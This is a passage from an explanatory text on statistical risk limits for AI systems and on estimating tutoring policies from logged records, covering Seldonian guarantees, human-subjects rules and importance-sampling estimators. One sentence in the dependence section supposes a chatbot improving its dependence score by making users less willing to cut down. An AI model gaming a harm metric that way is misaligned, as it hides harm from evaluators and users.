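D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns when run on D. The function g measures harm, shifted so that any value above zero breaks the limit. If at most 2% of pupils may fall behind, g is the share who fall behind minus 0.02. g can also express an upper limit on an average or on CVaR. δ is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks the limit. Thomas and his coauthors call algorithms that meet such requirements *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

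Setting δ to 0.05 means that if the developer could collect fresh data 100 times and run the algorithm each time, at most about five of the returned policies would break the 2% limit. It doesn't mean that 5% of pupils may come to harm. Any particular policy either breaks the limit or doesn't. A risk limit therefore contains two numbers, the ceiling and δ, and a strict ceiling gives little protection if δ is lax. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumor classifier whose false-negative rate must stay at or below 0.1%. With δ = 0.5, the algorithm could have up to a 50% chance of returning a classifier that exceeds that rate.

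Under this scheme, the designer of the algorithm has to make the guarantee hold, while the person who applies it, perhaps a diabetes doctor, chooses g and δ. She needs to be able to recognize a bad outcome, such as low blood sugar, but doesn't need to know which policies are safe. In Thomas and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, a standard algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar still often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

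The same researchers acknowledge that the guarantee covers only harms that somebody thought to name. In an earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), they also write that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a learning system will never behave undesirably.

### Compared with what, and for whom

In the insulin simulation, g was the harm expected under the new policy minus the harm expected under the old one, so the limit was *relative*. The 0.1% limit for the tumor classifier is *absolute*. The two kinds of limit can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an absolute limit allows at most 2% of patients to have dangerously low blood sugar in a given week. A hospital where 4% of patients now do would have to reject a program that lowered the figure to 3%, while a hospital where 0.5% do could accept a program that tripled it to 1.5%.

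Relative limits can let harm accumulate when a product changes often. If each version may raise the share of users harmed by 0.1 percentage points over the version before it, twenty updates can add 2 percentage points without any of them breaking the rule. The remedy is to compare every version with the same fixed baseline, and to add an absolute ceiling for harms that no comparison with a baseline could justify.

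A risk limit can apply to a whole population or to each group within it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and it responds harmfully in 40% of their conversations but never in anyone else's. If everyone talks to it equally often, the overall rate is 0.8%, which would satisfy a 1% limit for the whole population. The chatbot would exceed a 1% limit for each group, but an evaluator could detect this only if they could tell who belongs to which group.

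Thomas and colleagues' requirement applies to each limit separately, so with twenty groups and δ = 0.05 for each, the chance of exceeding at least one group's limit could reach 100% in the worst case. Dividing δ by twenty, to 0.0025 per group, keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but each group then needs more data, and the groups people worry about most tend to be small.

### What a clean test record allows

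How much data a limit requires is easiest to see when a test finds nothing wrong. Suppose a developer runs n independent test conversations and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

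p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (4.6/n for 99% confidence). So 3,000 tests with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To turn a rate into a number of failures, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies it by the number of queries, which here gives up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 1,000.

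The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out. If 2% of the testers are vulnerable and each tester has one conversation, only 60 of the 3,000 tests involve vulnerable people, and the upper bound on their failure rate is 3/60, or 5%. A million conversations with the same mix of users would include 20,000 with vulnerable people, and 5% of those is 1,000, so all the failures that the overall result allows could fall on the vulnerable group. Lowering their bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean tests with vulnerable people, or 150,000 tests if the developer recruits testers at random.

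Even these figures are optimistic if the tests resemble one another more than real conversations do. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that the dangerous errors of 34 models on a clinical benchmark clustered in a small set of questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them gave a high-risk answer. A test set that omits such questions will make a model look safe, regardless of the set's size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Ten-minute test conversations will not reveal a dependence that takes six months to develop, however many are run.

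### Limits for people who cannot consent

For decades, medical researchers have had to decide how much risk to impose on people who can't agree to it. In the United States, the main rules are the Common Rule and, for children, an addition called Subpart D. Both rely on an institutional review board, a committee that must approve a study before it begins.

The central idea is *minimal risk*. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, a study has minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort it may cause are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. For children, HHS then sets out four tiers:

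| Research | Main conditions | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | Adequate provision for the child's assent and parents' permission | Review board; one parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk, possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the available alternatives | Review board; one parent can be enough |
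| Slightly more than minimal risk, no direct benefit | Experiences like those the child already faces; vital knowledge about the child's condition | Review board; normally both parents |
| Research that fits none of the above | A serious problem affecting children's health or welfare; sound ethical principles | Review board and the HHS Secretary, after expert advice and public comment; normally both parents |

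The first tier is close to an absolute limit, and the second adds a relative one. None of the tiers contains a number. As the risk grows, the decision is made by people further removed from the study, and finally by a cabinet member.

Children who are able to give *assent* must normally do so. HHS specifies that failing to object doesn't count as assent, so an eight-year-old doesn't assent just by continuing to click through the tutor's exercises.

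A risk limit based on "daily life" can shift as daily life changes. If chatbots that flatter children become part of an ordinary childhood, one could argue that a study exposing children to flattery adds only minimal risk. The limit would then have loosened without anyone deciding it should. A review board can avoid this by asking which risks are reasonable in a child's life, as well as which are common.

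Trials that assign treatments at random have traditionally required *equipoise*, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* contrasts two versions. Charles Fried's required the individual investigator to have no preference. Benjamin Freedman's, from 1987, requires only that experts disagree, so a doctor who favors one treatment can still enroll her patients. Under both versions, nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse treatment.

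Equipoise fits awkwardly with a system that shifts toward the better action as evidence arrives, and Begg has called trials that do this "explicitly unethical". Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, reply that equipoise never required expert opinion to be split evenly. If 40% of experts favor a treatment, they argue, those experts may ethically give it to all their patients, so it can't be wrong to give it to some patients at random. They also say it would be wrong to give care that not even a reasonable minority of experts would recommend.

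A usable ban limits an adaptive system to exploring actions that at least a reasonable minority of experts would choose for the particular patient or child. Hints and worked examples both qualify.

A chatbot has too many possible replies for experts to review each one, so its developer would have to define the permitted replies by category. Equipoise is also necessary but not sufficient, as *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* stresses. For example, experts may disagree about which of two drugs is generally better, but a particular patient may be allergic to one of them.

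### When a product update is also an experiment

Most companies' product tests probably fall outside these rules. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and HHS defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company comparing two versions of its own chatbot can say it only wants to know which one to ship. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them a test is under way.

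The case for leaving this alone is that the company could give the new version to everybody without any experiment, so requiring approval only for the comparison punishes companies that measure the effects. The same overview describes what Meyer and colleagues call the "A/B illusion", in which people object to an experiment comparing two policies, either of which they would accept for everyone. Mazar and colleagues concluded from seven replications that this reaction is neither generalizable nor robust, but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, answer that the only direct replication among the seven reproduced it perfectly. Either way, unease about randomization is poor evidence of harm. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* adds that in medicine, minor changes to usual care may count as quality improvement,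 and that randomizing patients doesn't by itself turn an evaluation into research.

All this assumes that both versions are unobjectionable, which equipoise requires someone to establish. Although that is obvious for two button colors, it was not obvious for a chatbot trained on users' ratings, and the test included the users least able to protect themselves. The risk to a lonely teenager is the same whether or not the company hopes to publish the result.

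The ceiling on harm should be the same for research, product tests and full launches, but the review procedure can vary with the risk. A review board can't meet for each of a company's thousands of tests, but it could approve a class of them in advance, such as any comparison between forms of help that teachers already use. Applying the ceiling to launches as well means that companies can't avoid it by skipping the experiment.

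A statistician can work out how many extra tests a 2% limit would require and how many more policies it would reject, but no data can show that 2% is the right figure, so someone still has to choose it. The developer knows the system best but gains from a loose limit. Doctors and teachers know the people at risk but can seldom inspect the product. Patients and parents bear the harm, and they disagree among themselves, since a family with no good treatment left may accept risks that others would refuse. It would be sensible for the developer to propose a limit and for a body that gains nothing from the launch to approve it, after hearing from the people affected. That body should decide before anyone sees the results, or the limit will tend to be set just above the risk found in the test. Zhao asks medical studies to record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules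 must never be broken, which would at least let others see whose judgment they are relying on.

### Dependence on a chatbot

Some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, have no agreed unit or threshold. Thomas and colleagues' approach doesn't strictly need a scale, because g can count cases that a person judges to be harmful. An evaluator could follow users for six months and count those who decide to cut down their use but fail. The limit might then be that no more users fail under the new version than under the old one.

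Raters will disagree about borderline cases, so the evaluator should report the count under both a narrow and a broad definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* similarly uses three nested definitions of failure for unsafe replies. If the new version passes under one definition and fails under another, the body that approves the limit should choose between them, because the choice is a value judgment.

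Any such count is also only a proxy for the harm, so training can improve the count without reducing the harm. For example, a chatbot could improve its score by making users less likely to want to cut down, even though those users may be the most dependent. A limit on dependence is therefore useful mainly as a warning, because exceeding it is good evidence of a problem, while staying within it is only weak evidence that there is none.

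### A policy that sets back a few pupils

Suppose that with the new reading tutor, 95% of pupils score 2 points higher on a test three months later than they would have under the old policy, and the other 5% score 4 points lower. The average gain is 1.7 points, so the tutor meets a limit on average harm, but it breaks a rule that at most 2% of pupils may do worse.

Nobody can check that rule directly, because no pupil can go through the same term under both policies. A randomized trial shows how scores are spread under each policy, but not which pupils would have done better under the other. If 60% of pupils pass the test under both policies, the new one may have changed no pupil's result, or it may have led 40% of pupils to pass who would have failed and a different 40% to fail who would have passed. An enforceable limit has to be based on something a trial can measure, such as the average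 score of the lowest-scoring 5% under each policy, or the average within groups that the school can identify in advance.

If the pupils who lose ground belong to a group that the school can identify from its records, such as those still learning English, the tutor can keep the old policy for them, which removes the conflict. If the school can't identify them, it has to decide whether a likely gain for each child justifies a small risk to each. HHS's second tier for children suggests how to reason about this. Research above minimal risk must hold out a prospect of direct benefit to the individual child, so gains to classmates don't count. Every pupil has that prospect before the trial, but pupils still learning English lose it once the results show that they do worse. The tutor should then stop experimenting on them, even if the class average is still rising.

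## Estimating a new policy from old records

To apply a risk limit before launch, evaluators must estimate what the candidate policy would do. Running it on pupils would give the best estimate but would expose them to the risk the limit is meant to control. A school that has used an AI tutor for a year already has thousands of records of what help the tutor gave and how pupils did afterward. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed, without running it.

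### Reweighting the records

Suppose a school has records of 1,000 sessions. In each, a pupil failed a question twice, the tutor gave one kind of help, and the pupil then passed or failed the next question. The old policy gave a hint 90% of the time and a worked example 10%. The candidate policy would give a worked example 80% of the time.

| Help | Sessions | Passed | Old probability | Candidate probability | Weight |
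|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 900 | 540 (60%) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.222 |
| Worked example | 100 | 70 (70%) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |

Under the old policy, 610 of the 1,000 pupils passed, or 0.61. That average says little about the candidate, because worked examples would be eight times as common under the candidate as they are in the records, and hints less than a quarter as common. The remedy is to count each session in proportion. The *importance weight* of a session is the candidate's probability of giving the recorded help, divided by the old policy's probability of giving it:

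w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

To see why this works, start with the quantity the school wants, which is the average reward r under the candidate policy. In a situation s, it is

Σₐ π_new(a | s) × E[r | s, a]

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_old(a | s) changes nothing, but it gives

Σₐ π_old(a | s) × w × E[r | s, a]

This is the average of w × r under the old policy, and the school has 1,000 sessions from the old policy. So it can estimate the candidate's value as

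V_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ = (540 × 0.222 + 70 × 8) / 1,000 = (120 + 560) / 1,000 = 0.68

The estimate for the candidate is therefore 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the old policy. Statisticians have used this method, *importance sampling*, since at least the 1950s. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits a paper from 2000 with introducing it to policy evaluation. The reward can be any recorded outcome, including a harm. If r is 1 for each pupil who gave up and 0 for the rest, the same sum estimates the share who would give up under the candidate.

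The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that if the school could repeat the year many times, its estimates would average out to the true value, though any single estimate can still be far from it.

### How much the records are worth

Most of the 0.68 comes from very few pupils. The 70 who passed after a worked example contribute 560 of the 680 weighted passes, and if five more of that group had passed, the estimate would have risen by 0.04. The *effective sample size* measures this loss of information:

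ESS = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 6,444 ≈ 155

For judging the candidate, the 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 155 equally weighted ones.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* that the variance of the estimated improvement is at most the square of the largest possible reward, multiplied by 1/ESS − 1/n. For the tutor, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) could therefore be as large as 0.074. The estimated improvement is only 0.07, so the school can't yet tell whether it is real. It needs the confidence bounds in the next section to decide that properly.

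### Why long sessions are hard

A real session usually involves several decisions. The weight for the whole session is then the product of the weights for each one:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

If a pupil gets ten worked examples in a row, the weight is 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Under the candidate policy, this would happen to about 11% of pupils. Under the old policy, it would happen to one pupil in ten billion, so the school's records almost certainly contain no such pupil. If they did contain one, that pupil's result would dominate the estimate.

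The table shows how quickly the problem grows if the tutor uses the same probabilities at every step.

| Decisions per session | Largest weight | Sessions needed to match 100 equally weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 640 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 512 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 1.07 billion | 12 billion |

The evaluator can improve the estimate by weighting each reward by only the decisions that came before it, since help on the tenth question can't affect the answer to the second. This *per-decision* version is still unbiased and usually has lower variance, but it doesn't help when the reward is a test at the end of the session. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that even this version's variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps.

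*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) avoids the product by basing its weights on how often each policy would reach a situation and take a given action there. The weight for a pupil's sixth decision then depends on how common that moment would be under the candidate policy, regardless of how the pupil reached it. But someone has to estimate those frequencies for a policy that has never run, and the description of the situation has to include everything from earlier in the session that still matters.

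### Weighted importance sampling

Even with one decision per session, ordinary importance sampling has an odd weakness. Suppose the tutor's random choices had come out slightly differently, with 110 worked examples and 890 hints, and that pupils passed at the same rates as before (77 of 110 and 534 of 890). Nothing about the merits of either kind of help has changed, but the estimate is now

(534 × 0.222 + 77 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.735

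The candidate looks better only because more pupils happened to get the help with the large weight. *Weighted importance sampling* corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions:

V_WIS = Σwᵢrᵢ / Σwᵢ = 734.7 / 1,077.8 = 0.682

Another fix is to divide by how often the tutor actually chose each option. The old policy was meant to give worked examples 10% of the time, but in this sample it gave them 11% of the time. Using 0.11 and 0.89 in the weights brings the estimate back to exactly 0.68, because these estimated probabilities describe the sample better than the known ones. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) develops this idea for longer sequences.

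On the original 1,000 sessions, weighted importance sampling has a standard error of about 0.037, compared with 0.064 for the ordinary version, but it is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that record's result, so on average it describes the old policy rather than the new one. The bias shrinks as records accumulate, but when sessions are long, one enormous weight can leave the school with an effective sample size of little more than one.

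Researchers disagree about whether the weighted version's smaller chance error justifies its bias. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, rejected it because they thought the bias made it unattractive when the stakes are high. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that it tends to be more accurate in practice. For a school that will see only one estimate, accepting a small bias to cut the chance error by about 40% seems reasonable, as long as the effective sample size is large enough to keep the bias small.

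### Predicting outcomes with a model

The evaluator can also avoid weights entirely. The *direct method* uses the records to build a model r̂(s, a) that predicts the reward for each kind of help in each situation, then averages the predictions using the candidate's probabilities:

V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π_new(a | sᵢ) r̂(sᵢ, a)

The simplest model for the tutor uses only the two pass rates and gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68, the same as before. The methods can give different estimates when situations vary. If the records describe each pupil's age, past answers and time on the question, few pupils will match exactly, and the model has to predict results from similar pupils. This makes the estimate much steadier, but if the predictions are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and more records of the same kind may not fix it. Jiang and Li warn that this bias is generally hard to measure from the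 data.

*Fitted Q evaluation* extends the idea to sequences. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward a pupil can expect from now until the end of the session if the tutor takes action a and then follows the candidate policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the first estimate, Q̂₀, to zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded decision, take the reward r and the pupil's next situation s′, and compute a target: y = r + Σ_a′ π_new(a′ | s′) Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, a′).
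3. Fit a new model, Q̂ₖ, that predicts y from the situation and the action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new model in place of the old one.

In the first round, the model learns to predict the next reward. In the second, it learns to predict the next two, and after ten rounds it covers a session with ten decisions. This method doesn't multiply weights, so it avoids the factor of a billion. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the old policy's probabilities. But each round learns partly from the previous round's predictions, so an early mistake can spread through all the later rounds.

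### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here V̂(s) is the model's prediction for the candidate policy in situation s. The second term is the model's error on the help the pupil actually received, multiplied by the importance weight.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that 60% of pupils pass after a hint but wrongly predicts that 85% pass after a worked example. The direct method then gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.80. Of the 100 pupils in the original records who saw a worked example, the model predicted that 85 would pass, but only 70 did. The correction is 8 × (70 − 85) / 1,000 = −0.12, which brings the estimate back to 0.68.

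| Method | 100 worked examples in the records | 110 worked examples in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.68 | 0.735 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.68 | 0.682 |
| Direct method, wrong model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust, same wrong model | 0.68 | 0.668 |

In the second column, the doubly robust estimate is closer to 0.68 than the ordinary importance sampling estimate, even though it uses a bad model. This is because the weights multiply the model's errors instead of the rewards, and the errors are usually smaller.

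The name "doubly robust" refers to cases where the old policy's probabilities also have to be estimated. With enough data, the result is right if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities are right, but it may be wrong if both are wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, Jiang and Li require the evaluator to fit the outcome model on different sessions from those used for the correction.

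For longer sessions, they apply the same correction at each decision, working backward from the end:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ[rₜ + V_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

The method reduces the problem of long sessions but doesn't remove it, because the weights still multiply. Even a perfect Q̂ can't predict whether a particular pupil will have a good day, and large weights magnify that randomness. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore introduced MAGIC, which blends a weighted form of the doubly robust estimator with a purely model-based estimate. For example, it can correct the first few decisions with weights and use the model alone for the rest.

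Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, including grid worlds and a car-racing video game. Simulation let them run each candidate policy 10,000 times to learn its true value. No method was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best method's performance in 30% of the experimental conditions, fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 24%, and the best method based purely on weights did so in 5%. Every method performed worse when sequences were long or the old and new policies differed greatly.

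Those results favor models for long sessions, but the environments contained no children, whose behavior is much harder to model than a simulated car's. The researchers still recommend weights when sequences are short and the two policies are similar. A school whose tutor makes one or two decisions per session is close to that case and has less reason to trust a complicated model.

### What all the methods need

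Every one of these methods depends on four conditions:

- **The old policy sometimes did what the candidate would do.** If the tutor never gave worked examples to the weakest readers, no formula can recover how they would have responded. A model will still produce a number for them, but only by extrapolating from other pupils.
- **The records include whatever influenced both the choice of help and the result.** If teachers gave worked examples mainly to pupils who seemed to be trying, and nobody recorded effort, worked examples will look better than they are.
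- **The future resembles the past.** New pupils have to respond to help in roughly the way earlier pupils did, and a "worked example" has to mean the same thing in both periods.
- **The recorded outcome is the one that matters.** The 0.68 concerns only the next question, not what pupils remember later.

Methods that use weights also need the old policy's probabilities. A computer tutor can easily save them each time it makes a choice, but a teacher's probabilities have to be inferred from what she did. The first two conditions often fail, so a separate section covers them. The simplest protection is an old policy that made some of its choices at random, with known probabilities. The best-known demonstration in education got its data this way.

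### Refraction

Refraction is a puzzle game that teaches fractions by having players split laser beams to power spaceships. Many players quit early, so Mandel and colleagues wanted a policy that would order the game's concepts to keep them playing. The game could choose the next concept at six points, and 560 fixed orders remained after ruling out those that put an advanced level before its tutorial. An adaptive policy could also base its choices on how the player had done so far.

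For about six weeks, the game chose at random among the permitted concepts for visitors to BrainPOP, an educational website for schoolchildren, and recorded 11,300 players. Even with six decisions, any one complete order would have come up for only about 20 of those players on average, and fewer once some had quit. The researchers used per-decision importance sampling to make better use of records that matched a policy for only part of the game. They also tested each policy on a different stretch of days from the one used to train it, because children who play during a school holiday may differ from those who play in term time.

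The offline estimates suggested that an adaptive policy was best and that the order chosen by the game's designers was worse than random. The researchers then tested four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The adaptive policy scored 32% higher than both the random order and the designers' order, a gain of about one extra level per player. The designers' order was slightly worse than random, though that difference could have been chance. All four live results fell within the 95% intervals estimated from the old records.

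This is good evidence that the method can work with people, since a live test confirmed the prediction. But the setting was about as favorable as a real one can be, with randomized records, few decisions and a harmless activity. The intervals were also wide, which made the live result more likely to fall within them. And the reward counted completed concepts, which measure persistence more directly than learning.

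### A math tutor for children aged about 9 to 12

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), Ruan, Nie and colleagues used old records to choose a policy for a tutor that taught children the concept of volume. The children worked through a story with a friendly monster. When a child sent the monster a message, the policy selected the type of reply, which could be a direct hint, a guided question, encouragement or an acknowledgment such as a smiley face.

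In the first study, the policy learned live from children in grades 3 to 5. Its reward was mainly the child's improvement between tests before and after the activity, with a large penalty if the child quit. After 28 updates, the policy still hadn't stabilized. The researchers then used the records to compare 108 ways of training a new, fixed policy. For each, they trained on half the children's records, estimated the result on the other half with weighted importance sampling, and repeated this with ten different splits. The best was a small network that imitated the live policy's average behavior. A second study tested it on new children from a wider range of backgrounds.

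| | Study 1: control | Study 1: tutor | Study 2: control | Study 2: tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children analyzed | 68 | 258 | 18 | 17 |
| Average change in score (out of 8) | +0.44 | +0.84 | −0.22 | +0.70 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Children who had scored 0 to 2 on the first test seemed to benefit most, gaining about two points with the tutor in both studies. But only seven of these children used the tutor in the second study, and their advantage over the control group was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

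The result is encouraging for struggling pupils but provides little evidence about whether off-policy evaluation works. The control group had no story and no monster, so any benefit may have come from having a companion at all, whatever policy it followed. The researchers also did not test any of the rejected policies on children, so nobody knows whether the estimates led them to the right one.

### Learning from ordinary tutoring records

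Most tutoring companies have far more records than these two projects, but few of those records come from randomized choices. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) used 3.8 million answers from about 139,000 students in four datasets. Two datasets came from the ASSISTments homework platform, one from a game that teaches programming, and one from Pix, which tests digital skills.

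The researchers placed students and exercises on a single scale using the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a student's ability z and an exercise's difficulty d:

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z − d))

A policy chooses how difficult the next exercise should be. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and grows with difficulty for a right one, so the best policy sets the hardest exercises that students can usually solve. The datasets didn't include the old systems' probabilities of choosing each exercise, so the researchers estimated them from the exercises that students of each ability received.

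On students held out from training, the best learned policies scored 24% higher than the old policy on the 2015 ASSISTments data, 22% higher on the programming game and 39% higher on Pix, all estimated with weighted importance sampling. On the 2009 ASSISTments data, the gain was only about 7%, partly because the old system had set a narrow range of difficulties.

The 2009 data also revealed a problem with relying on a model. A model is *well calibrated* if, among all the answers it gives a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% are. The Rasch model's calibration error was 0.11 on this dataset and between 0.02 and 0.03 on the other three. Girard and colleagues then evaluated the policy that would be best if the Rasch model were true:

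| Estimate on the 2009 ASSISTments data | Old policy | Best policy according to the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, using the Rasch model | 0.651 | 0.787 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.641 | 0.537 |

The model predicted that switching policies would bring a 21% improvement, but the weighted records pointed to a 16% decline. The model seems to have overestimated how well students would cope with harder exercises, and a policy designed to do well according to that model exploited the error. Girard and colleagues recommend reporting calibration alongside any such evaluation. That is sensible, although a single badly calibrated dataset can't show how large an error is tolerable. The model could also be well calibrated on average but wrong about the difficult exercises that a new policy would set more often.

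Estimating a new policy's value can be harder when the old policy kept changing, as it did with Pix. For the policy Pix used in the final round, ordinary importance sampling gave a value of 1.78 and weighted importance sampling gave 2.17, against a reference value of 1.98. The researchers also had to leave out the first round because Pix gave every student the same exercise.

No student used the learned policies, so the gains are only predictions. They also depend on ability scores calculated from each student's full record, including answers given after the decision being evaluated. A live tutor would have less accurate estimates of ability, especially for new students. The reward also measures how well difficulty was chosen, which may not lead to lasting learning.

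Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, tested policies learned from old records on students in a university probability course. One policy, trained to imitate a small set of students' own study decisions, let students choose how to approach each problem and stepped in only when their choice differed from its own. Students who used it did better on the final test than those who got a version designed by experts without adaptive guidance. They also did better, after adjustment for earlier scores, than students whose policy was learned from a much larger set of records. It took a live comparison to show that more records do not guarantee a better policy.

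### Choosing between several policies

Developers usually compare several candidate policies and pick the one with the highest estimate. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, shows that this can select the worse of two policies more than half the time, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose one policy's estimate is 100 in 1% of samples and 0 in the rest, while another's is always 0.5. The first policy is better because its estimates average 1, but developers would pick the second 99% of the time.

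When sessions differ in length, importance sampling can rank a worse policy above a better one. In one of Doroudi and colleagues' examples, half of all sessions last two steps and half last 80. Policy X does well in short sessions and policy Y does well in long ones. Y is much better overall, with a true value of about 40 against 1.4 for X. The old policy chose between two actions at random, so a recorded session of 80 steps almost never matches what Y would have done, and nearly all the long sessions get weights close to zero. In a typical simulation, importance sampling estimated X's value at 0.98 and Y's at 0.01. Weighted importance sampling roughly doubled both estimates, so X still ranked above Y.

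A bad tutoring policy may drive pupils away early, which is a danger because the short sessions are then the ones the weights preserve. A second example shows a similar bias toward policies that collect small rewards quickly over those that earn larger rewards later. With 1,000 recorded sessions of 200 steps each, importance sampling chose the worse policy about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. This is a serious problem for using the weighted version on long courses.

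Doroudi and colleagues suggest making a separate weighted estimate for each session length and then combining the estimates. In their simulations this mostly fixed the problem, but it still made mistakes when two policies were close in value. The method is also harder to use when the policy affects how long pupils stay, because the evaluator must then estimate how common each session length would be under the candidate policy. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead leave out the weights for decisions that don't affect the final result. For example, if pupils do equally well after a warm-up question whatever help they get, the estimate can omit the weight for that decision.

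The researchers also give a condition under which importance sampling is guaranteed to pick the better of two policies at least half the time. For the tutor with one decision per session, and a true difference of 0.07 between the policies, the condition requires about 5,700 sessions, while the school has 1,000. The condition is deliberately cautious, so fewer sessions would probably be enough, but an estimate of 0.68 still establishes little.

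When a developer compares many policies, the highest estimate is often the highest partly by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the old policy, at 0.61, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.037. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.68, the same as the estimate for the promising candidate at the start of this section. In practice the effect is smaller, because estimates from the same records tend to rise and fall together. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing a policy with one set of records and estimating its value with a separate set.

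The policy with the best average results can still be wrong for some students. Gao and colleagues used five semesters of records from a university probability course to choose among four policies for students in the sixth. Each session had 12 problems, and the policy determined whether the student would work alone, get hints or see the full solution. The policies selected with most standard estimators were better than the weakest option but not the best available.

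The researchers' method sorted students into four groups based on what was known about them at the start, and chose a policy for each group. Its results differed most from those of standard methods among students who had been doing badly. In a group of 12 who tended to rush through the questions, the average learning score was −11.7 under the policies chosen by standard methods and +24.0 under the policy chosen for that group. In a group of six who overused hints, the figures were −19.9 and +31.7. With so few students, the exact figures are unreliable, and the interval for the −19.9 runs from −72 to +32. But the other 122 students that semester did well under either approach, so the average for all 140 was positive even under the policies chosen by standard methods. A developer looking only at that average would have missed the harm to the remaining 18.

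## Deciding with confidence whether a new policy is safe to try

Based on the reading tutor's records, the candidate policy has an estimated pass rate of 0.68, against 0.61 for the old policy. But a school that launched every candidate with an estimate above 0.61 would often be wrong. With 1,000 sessions like these, a candidate exactly as good as the old policy would get an estimate above 0.61 about half the time. A worse one, with a true pass rate of 0.55, would do so about one time in seven.

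The school can protect itself with a *lower bound*, a figure calculated from the records that falls at or below the candidate's true pass rate in at least 95% of the datasets the school might have collected. If the school launches only when the lower bound is above 0.61, a candidate that is no better than the old policy has at most a 5% chance of getting through. (For simplicity, take 0.61 as the old policy's exact pass rate.)

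### Computing a lower bound

The estimate of 0.68 is the average of 1,000 weighted results. Each result is 0 for a pupil who failed, 0.222 for one who passed after a hint and 8 for one who passed after a worked example. The results have a standard deviation, s, of 2.01, which gives a standard error of 2.01/√1,000, or about 0.064.

The *normal bound* assumes that chance errors in the average follow a bell curve, and subtracts 1.645 standard errors:

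0.68 − 1.645 × 0.064 = 0.575

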